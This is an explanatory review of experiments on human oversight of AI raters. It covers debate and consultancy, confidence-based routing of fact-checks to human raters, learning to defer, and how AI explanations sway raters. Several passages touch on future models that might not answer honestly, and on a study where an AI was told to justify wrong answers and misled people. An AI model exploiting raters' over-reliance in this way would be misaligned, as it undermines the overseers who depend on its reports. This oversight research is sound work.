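The second experiment gave people a much better chance of beating GPT-4. The researchers hired 106 freelancers and paid them at least $17.50 a question. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time, and participants were right 74% of the time. A second group, which also received GPT-4's list of points to look into, was right 73% of the time.

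The lists may have been too poor to help. Experts reviewed the lists for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong and judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong.

Ten more people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and averaged 73%. The group was small and not randomly assigned, so its average is weak evidence, but the individual scores varied widely. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Scores among those who saw GPT-4's answers were clustered much more tightly around 75%, the score anyone would get by always agreeing with it. Seeing the AI's answers may have raised the scores of weak researchers and lowered those of strong ones,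 leaving the average unchanged. Testing this would require a larger randomised experiment.

*Confirmation bias* limits its conclusions to these simple forms of help and notes that expert raters might do better. Even so, the second experiment is hard to dismiss, because the participants had time, money and the open web and still did no better than they would have by copying GPT-4.

### Debate before human judges

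Oversight researchers have also tested debate, a more elaborate form of help. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier experiments. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not make judges more accurate on questions about QuALITY stories. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped when only the debaters could read the story. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges under the same condition, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the results.

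These later successes were mostly improvements over consultancy, in which researchers assign a single consultant an answer to argue for, and that answer is wrong half the time. A judge who always believes the consultant will therefore be right half the time. Khan and colleagues found that judges did worse with stronger consultants, because the judges agreed with them more often. Beating consultancy shows that debate protects judges against a consultant who may be arguing for a wrong answer, but it doesn't show that judges do better than an AI that has read the story and gives its best answer.

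A harder test, used in the GPT-4 experiment, is "open consultancy", in which the AI chooses the answer it argues for. *Confirmation bias* reported that, to its researchers' knowledge, no published experiment with human judges and a leading model had yet shown any oversight method beating open consultancy.

Supporters of debate can reply that laboratory accuracy is the wrong comparison. A model's score when it works alone measures how often it is right when it is trying to answer correctly, and oversight is needed because a future model might not be trying. That is a good reason to test debate with advisers who argue for false answers, but it is not evidence that human judges add accuracy to the models people use now.

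Carro and colleagues ran new experiments with 507 people. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Judges chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that talked to a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

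The starting scores are low partly because the researchers made sure that about half of the judges began with a false belief about the subject. The debate group also happened to start 10 points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Debate looks less effective when the groups are compared by final scores (57.6% and 48.8%) than when they are compared by gains.

Before reading any debate, five commercial AI models judged between 85% and 93% of the statements correctly, far more than the human judges did, but the researchers had not given the models false beliefs. When the researchers instructed the models to hold true and false beliefs about the subject, in equal numbers, the models scored only 51% to 61% after the debate, about the same as people. So people seem no harder to correct than an AI model that starts out equally misinformed. But a developer who only wanted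 correct labels for these statements would have done better to ask one of the models directly.

Counting only the most confident judgements didn't close the gap. After a debate, judges reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 in little more than a quarter of judgements, and those were right 75% of the time.

### What the rater knows and the assistant does not

In the debates about hidden stories, the AI had information that the judge lacked. Getting such information from an AI can raise a judge's score above what they would manage alone, but it can't by itself put the judge ahead of the AI. To beat the AI, the judge has to correct some of its errors, which requires either knowledge that the AI lacks or some way of noticing that an answer is wrong.

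Debate without hidden information has a weaker record. According to Carro and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that it did not consistently beat judges who answered directly, and a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues found that it helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at picking the right answer. If that holds, debate helps in the same cases where the AI alone is hardest to beat.

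Psychologists use the term "broken leg" cases for those in which a person has relevant information that a formula lacks. In the 1950s, Paul Meehl imagined a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema. The formula may be better than any human forecaster, but a person who knows that the moviegoer has just broken a leg should overrule it. Campagner and colleagues include such cases in their mathematical account of when a combination can beat either side alone, and describe them as relatively uncommon.

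People can sometimes catch an AI's errors without outside knowledge. Some of the people who chatted with GPT-3.5 did so by getting it to contradict itself. An AI can learn to do this too. The researchers showed GPT-3.5 each participant's conversations and told it to imitate that person's way of questioning on 72 new questions. It scored 84.9% when imitating the best participant, compared with 75% when asked directly. This was the best of 192 attempts, so some of the gain may be luck, and *Confirmation bias* suggests that the gain came mainly from giving the model more steps in which to reconsider. If the gain is real, the assistant can now use a skill that once gave a person an edge over it, and assisted raters have to beat a score about 10 points higher.

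Raters who check facts will find this standard hard to meet, because they search the same web as the assistant and rarely have a source it could not find. Raters in the comparison by Shi and colleagues still got many items right that the AI got wrong, so they do have something to add, but those items are hard to identify. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof by Peng and colleagues that a rule based only on overall accuracy cannot, in general, beat both the human and the AI.

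In nearly all of these experiments, the person decided, item by item, whose answer to use. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis decided in advance which parts of the task went to people and which to the AI. Their average result was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero (*g* = 0.22 against the better side). The 2026 analysis, which had more studies to draw on, found that combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, both against people alone and against the better side. Studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways too, and Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled experiments to test whether the division itself made the difference.

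## When does splitting the work between AI and human raters beat either alone?

People with an AI assistant have to decide for each item whether to trust its answer or their own, and in many experiments they chose badly. Hybridisation uses a fixed rule to make that choice, and a wrong AI verdict can't mislead the human raters because they don't see it. The combination beats either alone if the rule can identify the items on which people are more accurate than the AI.

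### Routing by confidence

Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's most common verdict on a sentence if the share of runs that agreed on it was above a threshold. Otherwise, several people rated the sentence and their majority vote decided.

Repeated runs differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. For the sentence about algae, one run might search for "nitrogen algae growth" and another for "causes of green lakes", and the two searches might return different pages.

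The method assumes that verdicts vary more from run to run on the items the AI gets wrong. This is plausible where the evidence is thin or mixed. The assumption fails when something, such as a myth that many websites repeat, pushes the runs towards the same mistake. Nearly all the runs then agree on the wrong verdict, so no human rater sees the item.

### Where the gain comes from

On the items that the rule leaves to the AI, the hybrid gives the same answers as the AI alone. Any difference in accuracy must come from the items it sends to people:

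*gain over the AI = share of items sent × (human accuracy − AI accuracy on those items)*

If the rule sends 20% of the items to people, and they get 75% of those right where the AI would get 65%, the hybrid is two percentage points more accurate than the AI alone. People can be much less accurate than the AI overall and still improve on its accuracy, as long as they are more accurate on the items they receive.

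The hybrid must also beat the human raters, and here the difference comes from the items that people don't get:

*gain over the human raters = share of items kept × (AI accuracy − human accuracy on those items)*

When the AI is more accurate than people overall, only the first formula needs checking, because this second gain follows from the first. If people do better than the AI on the items sent to them but worse on the whole set, they must do worse on the items the AI rates.

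The difference in the first formula combines two opposing effects. Each time the rule sends an item to people, they may correct an AI error or replace a right answer with a wrong one. Shi and colleagues call the share of items in a dataset that only people get right the "opportunity" (12.7% in their data) and the share that only the AI gets right the "risk" (15.5%). Sending every item to people would gain the first share but lose the second, making accuracy 2.8 percentage points lower than with the AI alone. A useful rule has to select items on which people correct more errors than they introduce.

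### The first wave of the fact-checking study

Jain and colleagues' set of 1,918 Gemini sentences includes only those that all three trained fact-checkers agreed contained something to check. To build the AI rater, they had another group of trained people write fact-checks in a fixed series of steps, then trained Gemini 1.5 Pro to produce fact-checks in the same form. They ran the rater 50 times on each sentence and discarded runs that failed a formatting check, which required, among other things, that quotations match the search results word for word. On average, 33 of the 50 runs passed.

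In the first wave of human ratings, 475 people checked sentences without an assistant. Jain and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants, from a pool screened for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. Participants took a short tutorial and a quiz, then worked for one or two hours, doing their own research online. They rated an average of 42 sentences each, but the researchers counted only the first 28 from each person to limit the effect of differences in speed. This left an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. The researchers counted verdicts such as "Unsupported" and "Disputed" as "Inaccurate", along with tied votes.

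The table shows the results with a threshold of 0.62. The accuracies in the first row follow from the figures in the other two.

| AI confidence | Sentences | AI alone | Human majority vote | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92.4% | 82.2% | 92.4% (AI) |
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% | 71.3% (people) |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% |

The 280 low-confidence sentences made up 14.6% of the set, and people were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on them. The formula gives a gain of 0.146 × 10.8 = 1.6 points, which takes the AI's 87.7% to the hybrid's 89.3%. The gain was statistically significant (p = 0.012), though it meant only about 30 more correct verdicts out of 1,918.

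People also find the low-confidence sentences harder, but their accuracy falls only 11 points between the first row and the second, while the AI's falls 32. If both had fallen 32 points, people would have been further behind the AI on the hard sentences than they are overall, and sending people any sentences would have lowered accuracy.

The hybrid also needs far less human work. At 5.5 ratings per sentence, the 280 sentences take about 1,540 ratings, compared with about 10,500 for the full set. A developer switching from human raters alone would get better labels with 15% of the effort. A developer switching from the AI alone would need about 50 human ratings for each additional correct verdict.

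Part of the gain comes from majority voting. Individual raters in a later, unassisted group were right on 67.3% of the low-confidence sentences. With only one of these raters per sentence, the gain would be 0.146 × 6.8, or 1.0 point.

Jain and colleagues report human accuracy on the full set inconsistently, giving 80.6% for the first-wave majority vote in the main text but 84.7% in an appendix. The hybrid beats both, so the finding of complementarity still holds, but the higher figure would cut its lead over the human raters from 8.7 points to 4.6. The hybrid's gain over the AI depends only on the 280 low-confidence sentences, so it would change only if the discrepancy also affected human accuracy on those sentences.

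Jain and colleagues also assembled this hybrid after the fact. In the first wave, people rated the full mixture of easy and hard sentences, and the rule then used their verdicts on 280 of them. Raters in a working system would see only the hard ones, so they might take more care, or get tired and discouraged. What they know about the routing could also matter. Jain and colleagues cite Bondi and colleagues on how messages about the AI's decision to defer affect the accuracy of the person who takes over.

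### Choosing the threshold

Raising the threshold sends people another band of sentences, on which the AI is a little more confident and usually more accurate than on the sentences they already receive. This is worthwhile as long as people are more accurate than the AI within the new band. The best threshold is therefore where the two are equally accurate within that band, even though people are still more accurate on average across all the sentences they receive.

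In the fact-checking study, accuracy peaked at a few thresholds, including 0.62, and the hybrid stayed more accurate than the AI alone up to about 0.74. The AI's confidence was 0.75 or lower on 611 sentences, about 330 more than at the 0.62 threshold. If sending people those extra sentences wiped out the hybrid's gain of 30 correct verdicts, the AI must have been about nine points more accurate than people on them. A designer who sent people everything below 75% confidence would have paid for more than twice as many ratings as at 0.62, with no gain in accuracy over the AI alone.

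Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain. This favours whichever threshold happened to suit those sentences, and the significance test doesn't account for how the threshold was chosen. They acknowledge this problem, which Xu and colleagues avoided in their own experiment by setting thresholds on 40% of the items and reporting results on the other 60%. The choice of threshold probably didn't create the whole effect, since a range of thresholds gave some gain in the fact-checking study, but 1.6 points is likely to overestimate the gain on new sentences.

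A threshold is also specific to the AI, the raters and the task. Confidence routing has added much less in other studies. Xu and colleagues gained 0.4 points over the AI alone, and the rules that Shi and colleagues tried scored an average of 0.3 points below the better single source.

### The errors nobody checks

Even perfect human raters could not have raised this hybrid's accuracy above about 93.5%. If they had been right on all 280 sentences, they would have beaten the AI by 39.5 points on those sentences, which would have added 0.146 × 39.5 = 5.8 points overall. Unassisted raters achieved a little over a quarter of that gain. Raters who saw the AI's search results and selected quotations did better, bringing the hybrid to 91.3%.

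Raters could not correct the remaining errors because no one reviewed the sentences where the AI's confidence was above 0.62. The AI got about 236 sentences wrong in all, and more than half of these (about 125) were above that threshold.

A higher threshold would show people more of these errors, along with a much larger number of correct verdicts. Above 0.62, the AI was right about 12 times for every time it was wrong, and the first-wave raters would have overturned more right answers than wrong ones. With more accurate raters, a higher threshold would be worthwhile and would raise the 93.5% ceiling. That ceiling therefore depends on both the skill of the raters for whom Jain and colleagues set the threshold and the quality of the AI's confidence scores.

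Confident errors may also do disproportionate damage in training, because an error that appears in nearly every run is likely to recur on similar sentences and so won't average out. Shi and colleagues recommend testing new methods on confidently wrong answers because routing may exclude these from human review. A developer could also send human raters a small random sample of the high-confidence items. This would correct few errors directly, but it would help the developer estimate how common such errors are and what kinds of sentence they affect.

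### Learning when to defer

Machine-learning researchers studied this kind of routing before anyone used it to oversee AI. In selective prediction, also called rejection learning, a model may decline to answer when it is unsure. Training usually includes a fixed penalty for each refusal so that the model doesn't refuse everything. A fixed penalty in effect assumes that whoever takes over is equally reliable on every item.

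Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed penalty with the human's own error on each item, and named the result learning to defer. The two methods minimise different totals:

- Selective prediction: the AI's loss on the items it answers, plus a fixed penalty for each item it passes on.
- Learning to defer: the AI's loss on the items it answers, plus the human's loss on each item it passes on.

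Madras and colleagues proved that the two methods can be made equivalent if the human's loss (how wrong an answer is) is the same on every item. Their example of the difference is a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is poor at recognizing melanomas without pigment. Selective prediction would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognizing them, the model should answer despite its low confidence. Similarly, if a human decision-maker is biased against some group, a less biased model should pass fewer of that group's cases to the human, even when it is unsure about them.

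If only accuracy matters, the ideal rule is to send an item to people when they are more likely than the AI to judge it correctly. Jain and colleagues took human accuracy into account when they chose their threshold, but their rule then assigns each item based only on the AI's confidence. Suppose the AI has 60% confidence in its verdicts on two sentences, one about a film's release date and one about tax law. Most people could check the date in a minute, but few could settle the legal point. The threshold rule sends both sentences to people, whereas a rule that also used the subject could leave the legal one to the AI.

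Such a rule is hard to learn by directly minimising the number of wrong answers from the human and AI combined. A small adjustment to a model usually changes no answers, so the count doesn't show which adjustments would help. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) introduced a method that trains a classifier together with a "rejector", which assigns each case to the classifier or the expert. The paper showed that this problem is a form of cost-sensitive learning, in which some mistakes count more than others, and used that result to derive a smoother loss that training can minimise. The loss is "consistent", meaning that with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising it also minimises the errors of the combined system.

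Learning a rule for splitting the work requires many items with both a correct answer and a human answer, and the human answers have to come from people like those who will do the work. Shi and colleagues trained a router on records of whether people and the AI had been right, and its gains varied across datasets. Such records can also go out of date as raters gain experience or change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) studies these changes, which researchers call *expert drift*.

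### Training the AI for the items it keeps

A developer can also train the AI to be strong where people are weak. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) did this in *Learning to Complement Humans* by training a model together with the rule that decides which items go to a person. Unlike ordinary training, which counts a mistake the same whether or not a person would have caught it, joint training gives little weight to mistakes on items that will probably go to a person. Training therefore focuses on the items the model will have to handle alone.

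They compared this joint training with the usual approach, in which developers train the model first and add the routing rule afterwards. They measured total loss, which combined errors with a penalty for consulting people. One task was to sort images of galaxies into five classes with help from a single volunteer, who could be wrong. Joint training cut the loss by 21–73% for the simplest version of one type of model and by 10–15% for a larger version.

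The other task was to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using 127 images that pathologists had also judged under time pressure. More than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group that made up 10% of the images. The model trained in the usual way was wrong on 29% of that group. The jointly trained model made no errors there, but it made more errors on images that pathologists almost always got right. The overall loss fell by about 2%. The result shows how joint training is supposed to work, but the group where pathologists made most of their errors contained only about 13 images, so the exact figures could easily be due to chance.

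Wilder and colleagues found that joint training helped most when the model was small, because a small model can't be good at everything and has to specialize. Today's AI raters are very large models, so they may gain less, and a developer who uses another company's model may be unable to retrain it. Joint training also had a larger advantage when the researchers counted a missed cancer as twice as bad as a false alarm. This finding looks more relevant to oversight, because for raters who check for dangerous outputs, approving a harmful answer is usually worse than flagging a harmless one.

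### Blending the two answers

Routing uses one answer and discards the other, while blending combines both, giving more weight to the more reliable or more confident side. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out when blending helps. They required a human–AI pair to beat both a pair of humans and a pair of AI models. Any second opinion can improve accuracy, so this comparison tests whether one from the other kind of judge helps more.

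In their mathematical model, each judge gives every possible answer a score. Let *h* be how far the human's score for the right answer stands out from the scores for wrong answers, relative to the random variation in the scores. Let *m* be the same for the AI, and *ρ* the correlation between the two sides' random variation. If the amount of variation is the same on both sides, the strength *r* of the best combined judgement is given by

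*r*² = (*h*² + *m*² − 2*ρhm*) / (1 − *ρ*²)

and a higher *r* means higher accuracy. For two equally strong judges, *r* is √(2/(1 + *ρ*)) times the strength of one. With no correlation, two judges are 41% stronger than one. With a correlation of 0.4 they are 20% stronger, and with 0.7 only 8%.

Steyvers and colleagues collected human and AI judgements of 4,800 images that they had made harder to recognize by adding visual noise. The correlation was about 0.4 between a human and an AI model, about 0.7 between two humans, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two models. Human–AI pairs generally did best, but a human paired with AlexNet, an older and weaker model, did not always beat two humans.

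Different errors are therefore not enough when one side is much weaker. Steyvers and colleagues based their predictions on correlations of 0.33 between human and model and 0.71 between two models. With these values, the formula implies that a human must be at least 72% as strong as the model for a human–AI pair to beat two models. If the human is weaker, adding a second model works better, even though its errors are more like the first model's.

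Language models show a similar pattern. Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of human groups and those of an AI model, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. A rule that always sided with whichever was right would score 78.1–79.1% when combining a human group with one model, but only 74.9% when combining the two models.

*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the blending method to language models. It measures the model's confidence using perplexity, which is how improbable text is under the model, and learns the correlation between human and AI from data. The drawback for oversight is that blending needs a human judgement on every item it is meant to improve, so using it on the whole fact-checking set would have taken the full 10,500 ratings.

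### Routing preference labels

A developer can route the preference comparisons used in RLHF in the same way, by having an AI judge compare the two answers repeatedly and sending people the comparisons where its verdicts are almost evenly split. The gain formula still applies, but accuracy is harder to define. A fact-check usually has a right answer even when the AI's confidence is low, whereas low confidence in a comparison may mean that the two answers are equally good, and paying people to choose between them would then add little except noise. Before using such a rule, a developer would want to know whether human raters agree with one another on the comparisons they are sent.

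Uncertain cases can go to another AI model instead of a person. A reward model is cheap to run, but it becomes less reliable on text unlike its training data. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends the comparisons on which the reward model is uncertain to a stronger, more expensive language model. The same formula determines the gain, with the stronger model's accuracy in place of human accuracy. This suits RLHF in which the language model keeps producing new answers during training, since waiting for people to judge them would slow training down. But if the correlations that Shi and colleagues found between AI models hold here too, the stronger model will miss some errors that a person would have caught.

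Mixing labels from people and AI can also teach a reward model inconsistent preferences, a problem that does not arise when everyone is checking facts against the same evidence. For example, suppose the AI judge prefers short answers and the human raters prefer thorough ones. If the AI labels the easy comparisons and people label the hard ones, the reward model will learn to favor short answers in easy cases and thorough answers in hard ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a precaution against this. Its AI judges used the same guidelines as the human annotators, with small changes such as removing references to web search for models that could not search, and also saw up to eight labeled comparisons. Shared instructions make the two sets of labels easier to combine, but people and AI may still apply the instructions differently.

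## What should raters be shown when the assistant is less accurate than they are?

On the 280 low-confidence sentences in the fact-checking study, the AI was right less often than individual unaided raters (60.5% against 67.3%). It may still help them, because checking a fact takes several steps, and an AI that often reaches the wrong verdict may be good at finding the right web page. Jain and colleagues therefore tested which parts of the assistant's work to show raters on these sentences.

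### Nine forms of help

For this second wave of ratings, Jain and colleagues split Prolific raters into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and each of the other nine saw a different form of help. The raters covered the 611 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.75 or lower, in case assistance made it worthwhile to send people more sentences, but the main analysis covers only the 280 at 0.62 or lower. As in the first wave, everyone could do their own research online.

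The researchers could show or hide each of five parts of the assistant's output: search results, with a short extract from each page; quotes from those extracts, usually a couple of sentences long; reasoning about how the quotes relate to each claim; verdicts on each claim and on the whole sentence; and a confidence rating of low, medium or high, with a rounded percentage.

One group saw only the search results, and another saw the search results and the quotes. Six groups saw other combinations, from the overall verdict alone to all five parts. The last group saw two fact-checks supporting opposite verdicts, as in a debate. Every assisted group also read warnings that the information could be misleading, and the display described each verdict as a prediction that could be wrong.

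The sample fact-check about strawberries shows how hiding the assistant's reasoning can affect what a rater notices. The assistant based its "Accurate" verdict on a figure of 58.8 mg of vitamin C per 100 g of fruit. But according to one of its own quotes, the vitamin C content of fresh strawberries "generally ranges from 5 to 50 mg/100 g". At the bottom of that range, 100 g would supply only an eighth of the 40 mg an adult needs daily. The assistant doesn't mention this in its reasoning. A rater who saw only the quotes would have to compare the figures and might notice the conflict, while a rater who also saw the reasoning could accept its conclusion without reading as far as that quote.

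### What each form gained and lost

Search results with quotes raised accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3% (p = 0.023). No other form of assistance made a significant difference overall. Raters who saw only the search results scored 68.7%, and those who saw the two-sided debate scored 64.9%.

The overall scores hide large differences between the sentences the assistant got right and the ones it got wrong:

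| What raters saw | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate calculated from the other two scores in that row and the assistant's 60.5% accuracy. The unaided group's baseline of 67.3% appears in the paper's statistical appendix and agrees with the group's scores on the two kinds of sentence, but a figure caption gives 69.3%. If the caption were correct, the gain from quotes would be four points instead of six.

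Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdicts to the quotes moved raters towards its answer by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. Compared with unaided raters, raters who saw all three were 14.7 points more accurate where the assistant was right and about 16.5 points less accurate where it was wrong. They still rejected many of the wrong verdicts, so they were not copying the assistant blindly.

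The break-even rule shows how little this form of help achieved. With a gain (*G*) of 14.7 and a loss (*L*) of 16.5, the assistant has to be right on 16.5 / (14.7 + 16.5), or about 53%, of the sentences for the help to do any good. It was right on 60.5%, so the net effect was

0.605 × 14.7 − 0.395 × 16.5 = 8.9 − 6.5 = 2.4 points

which is too small to distinguish from chance with groups of this size. Nearly three quarters of the benefit went to making up for the harm. On a set of harder sentences, where the assistant was right only half the time, the same help would have made raters slightly worse.

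Compared with no help, the quotes raised raters' accuracy by only 8.0 points where the assistant was right, but they also raised it by 2.5 points where the assistant was wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. On these estimates, the quotes would help however often the assistant's verdict was wrong, so there is no break-even accuracy.

Adding the assistant's confidence did not solve the problem. Raters who saw all five parts scored 84% where the assistant was right but did significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. Raters who saw a verdict and a confidence level without evidence also did significantly worse where the assistant was wrong (p = 0.042). A bare verdict did not significantly lower accuracy, so Jain and colleagues conclude that raters tend to over-rely on a verdict when it comes with other output from the assistant.

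The results don't support such a sharp distinction. The regression coefficient for a verdict with confidence was −0.356, or a drop of roughly nine points. Among the forms that Jain and colleagues count as causing no significant harm, the worst had a coefficient of −0.343, almost the same. It would be unwise to conclude that a verdict is safe when shown alone.

The assistant took its quotes from the search results, so raters who saw only the search results could open much the same text but had to find the useful sentences themselves. Jain and colleagues suggest that these raters may have ignored the help, since it made no difference whether the assistant was right or wrong. However, they took longer per sentence than any other group, which suggests that they read the results but got little from them. If so, the quotes helped because the assistant had already selected the useful sentences.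 The difference between the two groups was not significant, though, so this remains a guess.

### When the verdict is wrong but the evidence is sound

An earlier experiment gives some idea of how often an AI has the right evidence and draws the wrong conclusion.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge claims that other people had written from Wikipedia pages with the aim of fooling readers. Each person judged 20 claims. One group of 16 saw only the claims. Another also saw ten paragraphs that a search system had retrieved from Wikipedia, and a third saw ChatGPT's explanation of whether the claim was true, which ChatGPT had based on the same ten paragraphs. A fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. (The last group read arguments for both sides.)

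| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

People were about as accurate overall with the explanation (74%) as with the paragraphs (73%), and the explanation took less than half the time. Overall accuracy and speed therefore favor the explanation. But on claims ChatGPT got wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than random guessing. Showing them the paragraphs as well did not clearly fix this, and they still did worse on those claims than people who saw only the paragraphs.

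Si and colleagues also checked whether the retrieved paragraphs contained every sentence needed to settle each claim. They did for 81.5% of the 200 claims, but ChatGPT was still wrong on 19.6% of those. So in about 32 of its 44 wrong verdicts, nearly three quarters, ChatGPT had all the evidence and misread it. In those cases, a person reading the same paragraphs had a chance to reach the right verdict.

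On the claims ChatGPT got wrong, people with the paragraphs were right only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The ten paragraphs came to about 1,900 words, and the relevant sentence could be anywhere in them. The quotes in the study by Jain and colleagues were much shorter, which may partly explain why raters could use them.

The experiments are not directly comparable. ChatGPT was more accurate than unaided people (78% of claims versus 59%), so it was not a weak assistant. The unaided people also had nothing to consult, so the gain from the paragraphs mostly shows that having a source is better than having none. In the fact-checking study, the quotes had to improve on what raters could find for themselves, which is harder.

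Even when the verdict is hidden, the evidence shown can still favor it. Jain and colleagues ran the AI many times on each sentence and displayed one run that agreed with the majority verdict. On the low-confidence sentences, at least 38% of the usable runs had reached the opposite verdict, but raters who saw quotes did not see any chosen by those runs. When the majority was wrong, the quotes came from a run that was also wrong. The quotes did no measurable harm, which is encouraging, but raters might have done better with quotes from runs on both sides.

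### How firm is the result for quotes?

The quotes' p-value of 0.023 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of help against one unaided group. If all nine were useless and the tests were independent, at least one would produce a p-value below 0.05 about 37% of the time. A common correction for nine tests would require a p-value below 0.0056, which the quotes don't meet. The tests weren't independent, though, because they all used the same unaided group. If that group was unusually weak, all nine forms of help would have looked better than they were.

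In direct comparisons between the forms, which avoid the shared baseline, raters who saw quotes did significantly better than those who saw the debate (p = 0.003) or a verdict with a confidence level (p = 0.043), but not significantly better than those who saw any of the other six forms. The study therefore doesn't establish that quotes are the best thing to show. It gives much stronger evidence that showing reasoning with a verdict misleads raters where the assistant is wrong (p < 0.001), a result that would remain significant after the correction.

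The evidence that quotes do no harm comes from only about 110 sentences, the ones the assistant got wrong. Judging by the standard errors for other forms of help, the estimated 2.5-point gain could be off by about eight points in either direction, so a true loss of five or six points is possible. Even with a loss that large, quotes would still be worth showing on these sentences, because they would help overall if the assistant was right more than about 43% of the time, and this one was right 60.5% of the time.

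The finding is also more credible because the team had the comparison in mind before it had results to present. In her July 2024 talk, Bridgers listed the choices to be tested, including whether to show verdicts and whether to show all the search results or only the cited evidence. She also described the test for over-reliance that the study later used, so the team had already planned to split the results by whether the assistant was right. When the quotes condition was repeated with bonus payments for accuracy, raters scored a similar 72.4%, but unaided raters who could earn the bonus scored 68.9%, and the difference between the two groups was no longer significant.

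### From 89.3% to 91.3%

The second-wave groups produced too few ratings per sentence to benefit from majority voting, so Jain and colleagues ran a follow-up using only search results and quotes. They opened it to the whole rater pool, and 264 people took part, giving an average of 6.4 ratings per sentence. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority votes were right 84.5% of the time.

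Those votes were 24 points more accurate than the AI on 14.6% of the full set, which raised overall accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 91.3% for the hybrid. This was significantly higher than the 89.3% reached by the earlier hybrid, in which people worked unaided (p = 0.001).

The significance test can't show that the quotes caused the difference, because the two hybrids used different raters at different times. The unaided votes came from the first wave, while the follow-up was open to everyone who had taken part before, many of whom had gained practice since then. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may help explain the high accuracy. In a third wave, experienced raters scored 74.1% on these sentences without help, only a percentage point below what raters in the follow-up scored with quotes.

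The second wave allows a fairer estimate, since its groups came from one pool and worked over the same period. Quotes raised individual accuracy there by six points. Voting can magnify such a gain. If five raters make independent errors, raising their individual accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3% raises the accuracy of their majority vote from 79.9% to 87.8%, about eight points. But majority votes in the follow-up were 13 points more accurate than in the first wave (84.5% against 71.3%). Something else, probably practice, may account for the other five points.

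If quotes had added eight points to the first wave's votes, the hybrid would have reached about 90.4%. This estimate is rough because real raters share many of their errors, which makes voting less helpful. With one rater per sentence, the six-point gain would have added only 0.9 points to the hybrid's accuracy, or about 17 more correct verdicts out of 1,918.

These doubts concern only how much the quotes contributed, because the hybrid with unaided raters had already achieved complementarity.

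### Later tests of help without a verdict

In a more recent test, people who saw extracts from a source caught far more errors than people who read an AI's explanation. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had extracted from articles about wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had made 30% of the answers wrong. One group could search the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third read an explanation that they were told came from a different AI checking the answer.

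Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people accepted 86.5% of the answers when they had an explanation, 71.5% with the full article and 64.7% with the paragraphs. Together with the accuracy scores, those rates imply the following:

| What people saw | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 91% | 74% | 46 |
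| Three paragraphs | 83.1% | 84% | 81% | 33 |
| AI explanation | 80.8% | 98% | 40% | 25 |

The design put the explanations at a disadvantage, because Irons and colleagues had instructed the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. It sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead, but an AI that was trying to check the answers would have misled people less often. The experiment shows how readily people follow a confident explanation, but not how well such an AI would perform.

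The paragraphs also had a drawback, because people who saw them rejected 16% of the right answers, compared with 9% for people who had the full article. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may prefer to reject an answer when the extracts aren't enough to confirm it. The form of help made no difference to accuracy on simple answers, such as a location. On lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of an article, people with the full text were most accurate, although their lead over those with paragraphs was not quite significant. Short extracts may be a poor basis for judging long answers, at least when raters can't look further.

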